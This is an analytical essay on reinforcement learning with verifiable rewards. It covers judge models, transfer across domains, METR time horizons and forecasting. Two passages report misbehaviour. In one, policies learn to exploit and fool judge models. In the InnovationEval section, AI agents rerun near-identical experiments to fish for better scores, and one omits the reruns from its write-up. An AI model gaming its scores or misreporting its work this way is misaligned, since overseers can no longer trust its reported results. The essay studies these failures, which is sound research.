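Gupta and Joshi report that the method matched training on true answers for three models. In one comparison, the average score across nine benchmarks was 35.40 with the method and 35.56 with true answers. The scores were this close even though about 15% of the answers the pipeline accepted were wrong, since a translation into Lean can misstate the problem.

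Two other studies in their survey also found that a small amount of checking helped, depending on how the researchers used it. In one, obtaining correct labels for 20% of the problems prevented collapse if the researchers chose the problems carefully, but not if they chose at random. In the other, only 25% to 39% of the answers a verifier accepted were correct. Even so, giving accepted answers extra weight in the vote beat plain majority voting in all 15 comparisons, while discarding the rejected answers made results worse.

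The policy can even check its own solutions if checking is much easier than solving. Tests by He and colleagues used Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The policy wrote a solution and then judged whether it was correct. A model already trained to follow instructions improved from just over 60% to more than 80%. A base model succeeded with only one of two checking prompts, so the method depended on how well the model could follow the request to check.

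All these tasks have definite answers. The experiments show that developers can replace most of an expensive answer key with a cheaper check, but they do not show what could check an essay or a business plan the way Lean checks a proof.

### Whether most tasks can be made checkable

Ball, of Superficial Labs, argues that most requirements become objective once somebody specifies the context, but leaves beauty, humor and novelty to human preference. In the company's study, five people assessed 500 model outputs. Their agreement, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.42 when they judged whether an output was good medical advice. It rose to 0.73 when they judged whether the output recommended only drugs on an approved list and flagged reasons not to use them, and to 0.98 when they ran an explicit program and reported its verdict. Ball also says that 89% of the failures in the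 company's case studies of deployed systems were objectively checkable.

The agreement figures support a narrower conclusion than Ball's. People who run the same program should get the same verdict whether or not the program tests the right thing. A response can recommend only approved drugs and still be bad advice. The rubrics in the medical experiment were specific too, and the panel judged that training on them made the responses worse overall.

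DeepSeekMath-V2, a 2025 system trained to write proofs in ordinary language, is stronger evidence for the optimistic view. According to Ball, DeepSeek trained a verifier to apply explicit rubrics and list the faults in each proof, and added a check for faults the verifier had invented. The system solved five of six International Mathematical Olympiad problems and scored 118 out of 120 on the Putnam, a university competition where the best human score was 90. Like OpenAI's olympiad model, it reached this level without a formal proof checker. However, mathematicians mostly agree on whether a proof is valid, which makes this kind of verifier easier to train and test.

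Sceptics expect a policy to inherit the limits of the judge that trains it. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which policies learned to exploit ordinary judge models of every size. Judges that reasoned before grading seemed to do better, but the policies trained on them also learned to fool the stronger "gold" judge, and won 89.6% of comparisons on a creative writing test. Adding more judges may not help much, since another study found that nine frontier models made such similar errors that their votes were worth about two independent votes. Policies do not always exploit a judge's flaws, though. When researchers planted eight biases in judges, policies learned to exploit six of them, after 68 to 478 training steps, and never exploited the other two.

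The experiments so far support the optimists on individual requirements that somebody can state and check, and the sceptics on overall quality. Finding out whether a rubric measures the right thing is especially hard when the real result comes late. *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* gives the examples of building a business and winning a court case, where the outcome may take months or years and nobody can rerun the attempt a thousand times. A judge model could score a business plan against a rubric in seconds, but it would take years to learn whether high-scoring plans lead to successful businesses.

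## Experiments: whether gains carry over to tasks no program can grade

If training on mathematics and code improves a model's thinking in general, the model could get better at writing business plans even without a good reward for writing them. Developers would then need clear rewards in only a few domains, and the gap between checkable tasks and the rest should be temporary. If the gains are instead limited to tasks similar to those in training, the gap should last until developers find a good reward for each new area.

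Toner expects substantial spillover to tasks that can't be graded automatically. Reasoning models seem to have learned from mathematics and code to notice mistakes, backtrack, and break problems into parts, and these habits should be useful almost anywhere. Toner guesses that automatic grading will reach only a small proportion of the tasks people want done, but the spillover may be large enough for developers to get excellent results on many others with hand-made datasets of a few hundred or a few thousand examples.

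Because a pass-or-fail reward carries so little information per token, Ord expects reinforcement learning to make models very good at the tasks they train on and to do much less for everything else. DeepMind's Atari work is a precedent, since training on one game usually interfered with learning another. Pretraining text, by contrast, covers thousands of topics that developers weren't targeting, so a better score on one test used to come with improvements in untested areas. If Ord is right, progress on a targeted benchmark is now weaker evidence of general progress.

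### One base model trained in eight ways

Models trained with verifiers usually practice on maths problems, while models trained with reward models usually practice on conversations, so comparing them directly can't separate the effect of the reward from the effect of the prompts. *Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) varied rewards and prompts independently. Every run started from Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter model, and used the same algorithm for 15 passes through 5,000 prompts.

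The prompts were competition maths problems, questions from the web (mostly about science and engineering), or chat requests, such as one for affordable places to stay in Hong Kong. Either a verifier checked the final answer, or a reward model scored the whole response without seeing a reference answer. In the mixed runs, half the prompts were chat requests.

Two of the tests below use a judge model. Arena-Hard measures how often the judge rates the tested model's responses above those of an early GPT-4. AlpacaEval 2 makes a similar comparison against GPT-4 Turbo and adjusts for response length.

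| Prompts and reward | MATH-500 | HumanEval (code) | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Maths, verifier | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Web, verifier | 77.6 | 84.2 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Maths, reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Web, reward model | 78.6 | 78.0 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
| Web with verifier, chat with reward model | 77.6 | 81.1 | 43.6 | 72.9 |
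| Maths with verifier, chat with reward model | 81.0 | 81.7 | 46.5 | 76.3 |
| Maths and chat, reward model | 78.6 | 81.1 | 54.0 | 76.6 |
| Chat, reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

Maths training with a verifier, though unrelated to conversation, produced 71% of the gain that chat training produced on Arena-Hard, but only 45% of the gain on AlpacaEval 2. More training of this kind did not close the gap. General-Reasoner-4B, an earlier model trained with the web verifier on 46 times as many web questions, scored 30.3 on AlpacaEval 2 and 65.0 on Arena-Hard.

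Yin and colleagues explain the gap by what each reward measures. A verifier checks only the final answer, so it does not reward the other qualities that a chat judge scores. A reward model does reward them, but only if the prompts allow responses to differ in those qualities. Replacing the verifier with the reward model added 4.4 points on AlpacaEval 2 when the prompts were maths problems and 12.7 points when they were web questions.

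The maths results fit poorly with verifier's law. Chat training raised MATH-500 scores almost as much as maths training with a verifier, even though only 4.4% of the chat prompts concerned mathematics or statistics and none of the chat rewards depended on a reference answer. Yin and colleagues suggest that a strong reward model may have learned to recognize correct reasoning. The base model may also have had most of the ability already, since training on 1,000 chat prompts raised its MATH-500 score to 76.4.

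Maths training with the verifier reached 14.3% on the harder AIME problems, compared with 11.7% for chat training. But two runs with identical settings and different random seeds differed by 1.5 points on that test, so the advantage may be small. The runs were also short, and the harm from learned rewards tends to appear in long ones.

### Better thinking or better-formed answers

Base models often keep writing instead of answering a request and stopping. On Arena-Hard, 25.6% of the base model's responses hit the limit of 4,096 tokens, compared with 3.2% after maths training with a verifier. A judge could prefer the trained model simply because it finishes its answers.

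The paper's controls rule out better formatting as the main explanation for the gains in mathematics, but not in chat. Yin and colleagues found that badly formatted answers on MATH-500 fell from 1.8% to 0.6% of all answers, while reasoning errors fell from 26.6% to 19.6%, so formatting accounts for only about 1.2 of the 8.2 points gained.

On the chat benchmark Arena-Hard, chat training still beat maths training by 77.0 to 62.8 after the scores were adjusted for length and formatting. A second judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash, gave lower scores but also rated the chat-trained model higher. These controls show that length, formatting and the choice of judge don't fully explain the difference between the trained models. Neither control included the base model, so they can't explain why maths training raised its score from 26.5 to 64.2.

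A better test starts from a model that already knows how to answer requests:

| Starting model | Training | Maths score | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Maths, verifier | 43.6 → 46.8 (MATH-500) | 26.0 → 27.2 |
| Qwen3-4B after chat training | Maths, verifier | 79.2 → 80.4 (MATH-500) | 79.4 → 80.2 |
| An early version of DeepSeek-R1 | Mainly reasoning tasks | 59.0 → 74.0 (AIME) | 77.0 → 73.2 |

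The chat gain nearly disappears in all three cases. The Llama and Qwen models also gained little in mathematics, so they had little improvement to carry over. The DeepSeek case is more informative, because the model's reasoning improved a great deal while its Arena-Hard score fell. Its AlpacaEval 2 score rose from 50.1 to 55.8, but the large chat gains in *DeepSeek-R1* came in the last stage of training, which added general prompts and learned preference rewards. That stage raised AlpacaEval 2 from 62.1 to 87.6 and Arena-Hard from 75.6 to 92.3, while AIME accuracy barely changed.

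The coding gain in Yin and colleagues' main experiment deserves the same suspicion. Maths training raised the HumanEval score by 24.4 points for the Qwen model but by only 1.8 for the Llama model. A Qwen run that stopped after one pass through the maths problems scored 7.3% on HumanEval, far below the untrained model, while the main run scored 81.1% after five passes. A model is unlikely to lose and regain programming skill that quickly. Yin and colleagues think the early scores mostly reflect how fast each run learned the response format.

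So most of the jump on Arena-Hard probably came from the model learning to give proper answers. Maths training can even undo some of what a model learned from chat training. When the researchers applied maths training to the chat-trained Qwen model, its AlpacaEval 2 score fell from 61.2 to 52.2.

### Near and distant transfer

Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, derive guaranteed minimum accuracies for new problems of the same kind. These minimums are within 6% to 11% of what their trained models achieved. To cover a different domain, their theorem requires a labelled sample from that domain, so someone has to test the model there.

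Some of those tests are encouraging. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen base model only on maths. Its accuracy on GPQA-Diamond's science questions rose from 42.6% to 57.7%, and its score on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, rose from 29.7% to 40.6%. Its score on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions, rose only from 69.2% to 70.0%. Since this was also a base model, learning to answer in the right form may explain part of the larger gains.

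Test results for agents (models that act over many steps) are much less encouraging. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) took a 7-billion-parameter model that had already learned to follow instructions, trained it in one of five environments at a time, and tested it in all five.

| Training environment | Gain there, in points | Average gain in the other four |
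|---|---|---|
| Web shopping | +57.9 | +4.8 |
| Answering questions by searching | +14.9 | +5.9 |
| Crafting items in a game | +47.3 | +6.7 |
| Household tasks | +65.4 | +3.1 |
| Moving around a grid world | +21.8 | −3.2 |

Gains averaged about 41 points in the training environment and 3 in others. Grid-world training cut the web-shopping score from 29% to 10%. Within the shopping environment, however, training only on easy tasks raised success on hard ones from 17.4% to 77.5%. Programs can grade all of these tasks, so checkability doesn't explain the poor transfer between environments. The environments differ in the knowledge they require, what the agent sees and which actions it can take.

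Similar subject matter does not reliably predict which gains will transfer. In *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026), training on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, helped more with household tasks than training on web shopping did.

Results are also mixed when a task requires combining skills. In *OMEGA* (2025), a model often got more than 69% of problems right on single maths skills after training, but in most cases gained only about 6% on problems that needed two of those skills together. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), a model that had learned to write programs simulating moving objects did much better, solving 60% to 70% of some new combinations that it had almost never solved before. The paper attributes this to the fact that one can merge two simulation programs piece by piece, whereas a combined maths problem may need a new strategy. Even the simulation model stayed near zero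 on kinds of motion that required a different approach. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) also found only small gains on tasks that required a skill missing from training, while training directly on those tasks helped far more.

Training on mathematics may transfer weakly in part because models have already practiced so much of it. *Transferability for General Reasoning* (2026) measured whether updates from different domains push a model's parameters in the same direction, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. Nearly all pairs of domains scored within 0.15 of zero. Updates from questions about tables overlapped most with those from other domains, while updates from mathematics and code had less in common with the rest. The paper suggests that pretraining had already formed these two skills, so further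 training refines them without moving the parameters in directions that other domains share.

Developers can also train a model on a checkable task that exercises the skill they want. *Playing with Words, Improving with Rewards* (Deshpande, Shivagunde and colleagues, 2026) tried this for creativity, using the word game Codenames. The model is given two sets of words and writes a one-word clue for the target set. "Platform", for example, could connect "chair", "altar" and "stage". A second model guesses from the clue, and the reward is the share of target words it finds, minus penalties for wrong guesses. An 8-billion-parameter model improved modestly on 8 of 10 creativity tests and got slightly worse at reasoning. Models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters got better at reasoning but less creative.

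### From short tasks to long ones

Many tasks that are hard to grade are also long. *h1* (Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues, 2025) studied length separately by chaining grade-school maths problems so that each answer became a number in the next problem. Only the final answer was rewarded. The table gives the accuracy of a 3-billion-parameter model already trained to follow instructions.

| Problems in the chain | Before training | Trained on single problems | Trained on chains of up to five |
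|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82.8% | 86.8% | 86.0% |
| 2 | 35.1% | 37.1% | 58.5% |
| 3 | 20.1% | 21.4% | 36.4% |
| 5 | 3.6% | 3.9% | 9.8% |
| 8 | 0% | 0% | 2.2% |

The model solved 82.8% of single problems, so it would have solved 68.5% of pairs if its errors were independent. It solved about half that many. Long tasks therefore require skills beyond accuracy at each step, such as keeping track of earlier results, and training on short tasks did little to teach them. Making each step more reliable may help less than multiplying the steps' success rates would suggest.

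The order of training mattered too. The successful run began with single problems and lengthened the chains in stages. Training only on chains of five problems left accuracy on those chains at 1.5%, because the model almost never earned a reward. Using a simplified model of this process, Motwani and colleagues prove that the number of attempts needed for a useful update grows exponentially with chain length when training uses only full-length chains. They also prove that it grows only in proportion to length when the chains are lengthened in stages.

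Chain training also raised accuracy on propositional logic from 22.9% to 47.1%, whereas ordinary training on the same kind of maths problems lowered it to 12.4%. *Composition-RL* (2026) found a similar effect in larger models. A 4-billion-parameter model solved 69% of three-problem chains after training on linked pairs, compared with 40% after training on single problems. For a 30-billion-parameter model, the figures were 78% and 58%. Still, even the model trained on chains of five almost always failed chains of eight school problems, which are short tasks by the standards of office work.

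### What a model can lose

A verifier that checks only answers does not reward a model for keeping skills that don't affect those answers. *Beyond Reasoning Gains* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used only reasoning rewards to train a model that reads images and text, and the model's performance on a perception task fell by 7%. The usual penalty for drifting from the reference model offers limited protection because it compares the two models only on the current training tasks. Mixing perception and other general data back into training prevented the loss and left the model 2% better than at the start.

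Style can suffer for a different reason. Suppose someone asks a model to solve maths problems in the voice of a kindergartner, and the model uses a childlike voice half the time. If it reasons correctly in 20% of those attempts and in 80% of the others, rewarding correct answers also rewards dropping the voice. According to Oh, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *PerMix-RLVR*, training multiplies the share of each style by

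1 + (e^(1/β) − 1) × μ

and then rescales the shares to add up to 1. Here μ is the chance of correct reasoning in that style and β is the strength of the drift penalty. With β = 1, the childlike share falls from 50% to 36%.

In their experiment, RLVR on maths problems lowered a model's score for staying in character from 3.19 to 3.06. Adding a variety of personas to the training prompts raised it to 3.41 without reducing maths accuracy. Training the model to imitate reference solutions lowered the score more than RLVR did, to 2.53. Huan and colleagues found a similar contrast, with the IFEval score dropping from 69.2% to about 42% when the model imitated worked solutions. Reinforcement learning strengthens responses that the model already produces, which may be why it changed the model's word probabilities less than imitation did.

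The evidence on factual errors is mixed. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) cites one study in which imitation followed by RLVR reduced hallucination (false statements presented as fact), while either method alone increased it. Another study found that reinforcement learning often increased hallucination even after imitation.

RLVR narrows the style of a model's responses as well as its solution methods. *Detecting RLVR Training Data via Structural Convergence of Reasoning* (2026) reports that responses steadily become less varied in wording, logic and meaning during training, which is a drawback for a user who wants several different drafts of a story.

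Because the field relies on Qwen models, these losses may look milder than they are. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) found that Llama and Gemma models improved at weak skills but got noticeably worse at skills they had already mastered, while Qwen models mostly avoided large drops.

### What small models can show about frontier systems

Each of Yin and colleagues' main runs took about three hours on eight graphics processors. Frontier companies train for far longer, on many kinds of task, and can mix in chat rewards and general data. The side effects above are therefore better read as problems that developers have to manage than as predictions about finished products.

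Some findings hold for larger models. Yin and colleagues repeated four of their runs with an 8-billion-parameter model and again found similar maths scores and a wide gap in chat. DeepSeek's much larger model also needed preference rewards for its biggest chat gains. But the Codenames result reversed between 4 and 8 billion parameters, so it may not be possible to tell from a small model even whether a side effect will be good or bad.

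None of these experiments directly tests Ord's prediction, which concerns long training on much longer tasks. Frontier models' results on tasks that need judgment are more relevant, but outsiders seldom know what the companies trained on. Toner gives the example of Deep Research, an OpenAI product that writes reports from web sources, which OpenAI said it had trained by reinforcement learning on browsing tasks. Toner could not tell whether OpenAI had found a way to grade such tasks automatically at scale, or whether a little browsing practice was enough for a model that had already learned to reason by training on mathematics and code.

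## Comparing progress across domains

Frontier companies seldom disclose what they trained a model on, but outsiders can test the finished model. If clear rewards speed up progress in frontier models, those models should have improved faster on tasks that a program can grade. Software and mathematics do look well ahead of tasks that need judgment, but the size of the gap is hard to measure because the two kinds of task have no common unit. Some domains break the pattern, and these are the most useful for working out its cause.

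### Time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures tasks by how long they take people. A model's *time horizon* is the length of task, in skilled human time, that it completes half the time. To find it, METR times human experts on each task, gives the tasks to the model, and fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. The curve is logistic:

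chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a task takes a person, h is the model's horizon, and b sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. With b = 1, a model with a 27-hour horizon would complete 80% of tasks that take a person 6.75 hours and 10% of tasks that take a person 243 hours. All of these hours measure human time, not how long the model spends on the tasks.

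*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), published on November 20, gives METR's latest figures. Time horizons on its largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold a year. The longest was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. On coding and optimization tasks, models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested.

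METR's estimate of how fast time horizons grow is more reliable than its estimate of any single horizon. METR treats the human time for each task as exact, although it often comes from only a few people. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with that uncertainty included, and doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves were less certain. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would make every horizon 2.3 times longer or shorter, and counting failed human attempts raised horizons by 28% to 47%. It also remains untested whether METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people. If it did, those tasks would look shorter than they are for a typical expert, and true growth would be faster than measured.

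Long tasks are also scarce. After METR (2026) expanded its collection from 170 tasks to 228 in January, only 31 took people eight hours or more, up from 14.

A steady doubling time for AI time horizons does not necessarily mean that ability is improving steadily. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, estimated how difficult 228 tasks were for 26 AI systems. Difficulty hardly changed between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and those that take 30, then rose roughly with the logarithm of human time. Moving from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than moving from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases. In another domain, difficulty could be flat over a different range of task lengths, so the two domains could show different doubling times even if the models' underlying ability rose equally in both.

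The horizon also describes METR's tasks, not work in general. According to *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026), at an 80% success rate, horizons extrapolated from METR's trend are 33 times as long as the one OpenAI measured on its own internal work.

### Tasks that need a judge

METR's update also covered tasks that require judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes two such tasks. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did.

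In the same account, newer models such as Anthropic's Opus 5.5 reach "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. That is hard to reconcile with a count of zero useful designs, though perhaps a design can barely pass without being one that METR would want to run. A count of useful designs can also hide progress. If researchers would use only designs that score above 60, quality could rise from 30 to 58 while the count stayed at zero.

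The philosophy task is difficult for a different reason. Grading a model's scores requires deciding whose ratings of the arguments are right, and philosophers disagree. The result still matters for training, because judge models supply the reward on many tasks that lack an answer key. A model that rates arguments worse than people do is a poor substitute for human judges when training a model to write better arguments.

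METR (2026) made a similar distinction when it tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 before release. It called the model a substantial step above the earlier Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks, but thought it unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research and development. METR based the first judgment mainly on one task, a low-budget version of a contest to train a small language model quickly, and on information from Anthropic. Anthropic also had the chance to edit METR's summary.

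Models have clearly improved at mathematics. FrontierMath is Epoch AI's collection of very hard problems with answers that a program can check. When it launched in late 2024, the best models solved under 2% of them. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd recalls predicting 32% by the end of 2026, which was more optimistic than most forecasts. Models reached 94% by September.

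Creative writing is harder to track in this way. Its scores usually come from comparing two pieces, as in Arena-Hard, so they depend on the judge and on which model wrote the other piece. A model that beats an older one three times in four has improved, but that win rate can't be converted into hours of work or a share of problems solved.

### Whether the gap is growing

*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. It cites an experiment in which frontier agents attempted open-ended AI research and expert reviewers firmly rejected the resulting papers. The agents managed all the engineering, according to *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, 2026), so the failure lay in the less checkable part of the work. But the experiment covered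 two research questions at one point in time. It is evidence of a gap, but showing that the gap is growing would require measurements from at least two dates.

Anthropic has described the skills it tracks as all rising together. Ord expects that skills no program can check will plateau at a lower level. These views are hard to tell apart early on. Suppose two skills start at 5 points and follow S-curves with nearly the same initial growth, one towards a ceiling of 100 and the other towards 50. When the first has reached 17, the second is at 15. The difference becomes obvious only later, when the first is at 77 and the second at 44. So even if Anthropic is right that the skills have risen together so far, that would not refute Ord.

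The comparison also assumes that a point means the same amount of improvement everywhere. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no existing measure of AI has this property, unlike temperature, where one more degree Celsius is always the same amount hotter. Without such a scale, a claim that one domain is improving "twice as fast" as another depends partly on the choice of measure.

*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026), a test of research judgment, shows how much the choice can matter. A model designs experiments on a fixed problem, a separate coding agent runs them, and the model interprets the results and decides what to try next. It stops after 40 hours on an H100 graphics processor or 120 hours of real time. Sherburn recruited 24 human experts for the eight tasks and used the best expert attempt on each as the baseline. A model that reaches the expert's score with half as much computing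 counts as having twice the expert's taste.

On that measure Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, though the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37. The frontier models' multiplier doubled every 14 months from 2023 to December 2025 and has doubled about every 3 months since. But the same models show no acceleration in final score, which had a doubling time of 14.6 months throughout.

Both trends can be true because extra computing brings diminishing returns. If every doubling of computing adds 5 points and an expert reaches 60 points after 40 hours, a model that reaches 60 in 20 hours has a multiplier of 2 and finishes with 65. One that reaches 60 in 10 hours has a multiplier of 4 and finishes with 70. The multiplier doubles, but the final score rises by less than 8%.

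On TasteVal, the best model now beats the best of a small group of experts at designing experiments, a skill that seems to depend on judgment. This complicates the idea of a single divide between domains. But Sherburn made the skill measurable by narrowing it. The model doesn't choose the research problem, which is a large part of what people mean by taste, and it receives a numerical score for each experiment.

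### Computer use, which improved slowly

Checkability alone is not enough for rapid progress. Models have improved much more slowly at operating websites and office software than at mathematics and code, even though a program can tell whether the right item was ordered or a tax form submitted. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asks why in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*.

Patel answers that a task must also be "grindable", meaning that many copies of the policy must be able to attempt it in parallel, in a simulator that behaves the same way each time. Coding tasks meet this condition easily, because a developer can copy a software project a thousand times and set an agent to work on each copy. But a thousand agents can't practice the same checkout on Amazon, because Amazon will detect the bots and block them.

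GRPO makes the problem worse because it learns by comparing attempts at the same task. If a shop changes its prices or runs out of stock between two attempts, one may fail for reasons unrelated to the policy, and training will discourage whatever the policy did. A replayable environment removes that noise and makes attempts easy to run.

Developers can build replicas of Gmail, Slack and other popular applications, but Patel says this takes a lot of labor. Patel expects computer use to improve quickly once models can write faithful replicas themselves.

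Patel gives two other reasons for the slow progress. Models are pretrained on much less high-quality material that combines images and text, and video fills their working memory quickly, at about a million tokens an hour. At that rate, a ten-minute task would take about 170,000 tokens, or 14 times what DeepSeek-R1 used on a typical competition problem. Agents that use occasional screenshots instead of video need fewer tokens. Patel thinks replayability is the underrated cause but doesn't measure how much each cause contributes.

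### Forecasting, which improved quickly

Bots have caught up with professional forecasters, even though forecasting looks like a bad fit for reinforcement learning because a prediction about next year can't be scored until next year. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Ben Wilson (2026) compared a team of ten professionals with a team of the ten best bots on the forecasting site Metaculus. On questions from May to August 2026, the professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. Their lead had been similarly small that spring, and 20 points a year before that.

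Metaculus uses a logarithmic score. On a yes-or-no question, one side's lead is 100 times the natural logarithm of the probability it gave the actual outcome divided by the probability the other side gave it. A lead of 20 points means the professionals typically gave the actual outcome about 22% more probability than the bots did, for instance 61% rather than 50%. At 0.26 points, the difference is about a quarter of one percent.

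The delay matters less than it seems, because past questions have answers already. A developer can take a question that resolved last month, hide everything published after it opened, and score any number of forecasts in seconds. The forecasts don't affect the event, so one outcome can grade them all. The score is graded as well as automatic. If an event has a true chance q and the policy predicts p, the expected logarithmic score is

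q ln p + (1 − q) ln(1 − p)

which is highest at p = q, so the policy does best by giving its honest estimate.

A single outcome is a noisy measure of whether a forecast was good, since unlikely things happen. And if the model's pretraining data or search tool includes later news, training will reward the model for remembering or finding the answer rather than predicting it. Developers therefore have to keep replacing old questions with ones whose answers the model can't already know.

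So forecasting fits Patel's account better than a simple rule that late answers mean slow progress. But tournament results don't show what training produced the forecasts. Better search and general reasoning could have closed the gap without any practice on old questions, because forecasting also depends on finding relevant text and weighing it sensibly.

### Inventing a training method

Machine learning researchers can measure whether a new training method raises a model's score. Epoch AI's InnovationEval tested whether an AI agent could invent such a method from scratch. It compared the agent's work with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a form of self-distillation from a recent paper by human researchers. The two main models tested had never seen SDPO.

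In the experiment described in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 each got 3,000 GPU-hours, a strong existing method to beat and no internet access. They had to come up with ideas, write the code, run the experiments and decide what to try next. Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, but it made training much slower. Adjusting for training time cut this to 15%, and the method seems to have been copied from earlier work. Fable 5 reached only 2%, according to Owen's full report (2026), which amounts to no improvement.

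The agents also learned little from some of the experiments they ran. Although scoring was automatic, both raised their scores without improving the method by repeating nearly identical training runs until one happened to score well. If scores vary randomly with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of ten runs will beat the average by about 1.5 points even if the method has no effect. Both models recognized in their recorded reasoning that this would inflate their results. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", and Sol's write-up did not mention its reruns.

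Lack of ideas is only part of the explanation. GPT-6 Astra, a later model that apparently recalled SDPO from its training data, got the highest score with a partial version of it but still fell short of the original. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but stopped after several experiments gave discouraging results. Fable 5 did not match the original even when given the paper.

The amount of computing each trial needs helps explain why a measurable result has not been enough. A group of eight attempts at this task would use 24,000 GPU-hours, about a quarter of the computing in DeepSeek-R1-Zero's whole reinforcement learning run, and would produce eight rewards. A company could train on smaller versions of the problem, but a method that works on a tiny model may fail on a large one.

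The test is also demanding because SDPO is one published success, and nobody counts the human projects that used 3,000 GPU-hours and produced nothing worth publishing. TasteVal is easier in this respect because its human experts faced the same tasks as the models. It also gives the model a problem to work on and a coder to run the experiments, so Opus 5.5's success there is compatible with the failures in InnovationEval.

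### What each explanation predicts

These cases help to separate explanations that make the same prediction about mathematics and code. One explanation is that models have little control over exploration during training. In pretraining, a model predicts text that people chose to write, and in most reinforcement learning it attempts problems that people chose to set. It gets little practice at deciding what is worth pursuing, so training has few such decisions to reinforce. If this is the bottleneck, models should lag wherever the task includes choosing a direction, even when the final score is clear.

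| Explanation | Where progress should be fast | Computer use (slow) | Forecasting (fast) | New training methods (weak so far) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkability | A program can decide success | Does not fit | Fits | Does not fit |
| Replayability | Attempts can restart from the same point, cheaply and in parallel | Fits | Fits, using old questions | Fits, because trials are costly |
| Control over exploration | Somebody else has chosen the direction | Does not fit | Fits | Fits |
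| Abundant data | Pretraining covers the task well | Fits | Fits | Unclear: papers are plentiful, records of failed experiments are not |
| Laboratory spending | Companies invest the most | Unclear | Unclear | Does not fit, since companies are trying hard to automate AI research |

Replayability fits the three cases best, but three are too few to decide among five explanations. Patel also proposed it to explain computer use, so the computer-use column doesn't independently support it. It fits the last column only if "replayable" includes being cheap to repeat. A training run, unlike a purchase on Amazon, can start again from exactly the same point, but few people can afford to repeat one a million times.

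The explanations may also all be partly right. Reinforcement learning needs a score, tasks that can be attempted many times, and some early successes, and a domain that lacks any one of these will improve slowly. That would make checkability necessary for this kind of training but not sufficient, which is a weaker claim than Wei's law. Even then, a formal checker isn't necessary, since OpenAI trained its olympiad model on proofs that were hard to verify.

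Experiments could distinguish between the explanations more clearly than these histories do. If progress depends on control over exploration, letting a model choose its own questions during training should improve its research judgment even with a noisy reward. If progress depends on checkability, letting the model choose should help little until someone finds a better way to score the results. If computer use is improving slowly because its tasks are hard to replay, training on replicas of websites should speed up progress without any new pretraining data.

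### Four ways a task can be hard to check

"Hard to check" covers at least four different problems, and they call for different remedies.

Some tasks have results that can be checked, but only at high cost, such as testing whether a chemical reaction or a new training method works. A $3,000 budget pays for 300,000 attempts if each check costs one cent, but only six if each costs $500. Cheaper computing, better simulators and laboratory robots would all help, so these domains should progress as costs fall, even without new ideas about what to reward.

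Other tasks are slow to check. Developers can use past outcomes instead of waiting for new ones if the policy's answer wouldn't have changed the outcome. They can grade a new forecast on an old question because the forecast doesn't affect the result. They can't grade a new business plan on an old business's records in the same way, because the records show what happened after the owner's actual decisions and can't establish what would have happened under others. Patel makes the same point about election campaigns and court cases. Trading falls in between, since developers can use old prices to grade a small trade fairly well, but a large one would have moved the market.

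In subjective tasks, the right answer depends on the person. If one reader likes spare prose and another likes ornate prose, averaging their ratings produces a reward that suits neither. A developer could reward the policy for pleasing each reader separately, which removes the disagreement, but the policy would then have to learn each reader's taste from far fewer ratings than millions of readers provide together.

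Reward signals are even less reliable for tasks whose correct answers are disputed. People may agree that a philosophical argument is either sound or unsound and still disagree about which it is. Adding judges does not help if the average opinion is wrong. If a policy found a correct argument that most experts rejected, training on their ratings would discourage that argument. Philosophy has no equivalent of the formal proofs that can show when experts are wrong in mathematics.

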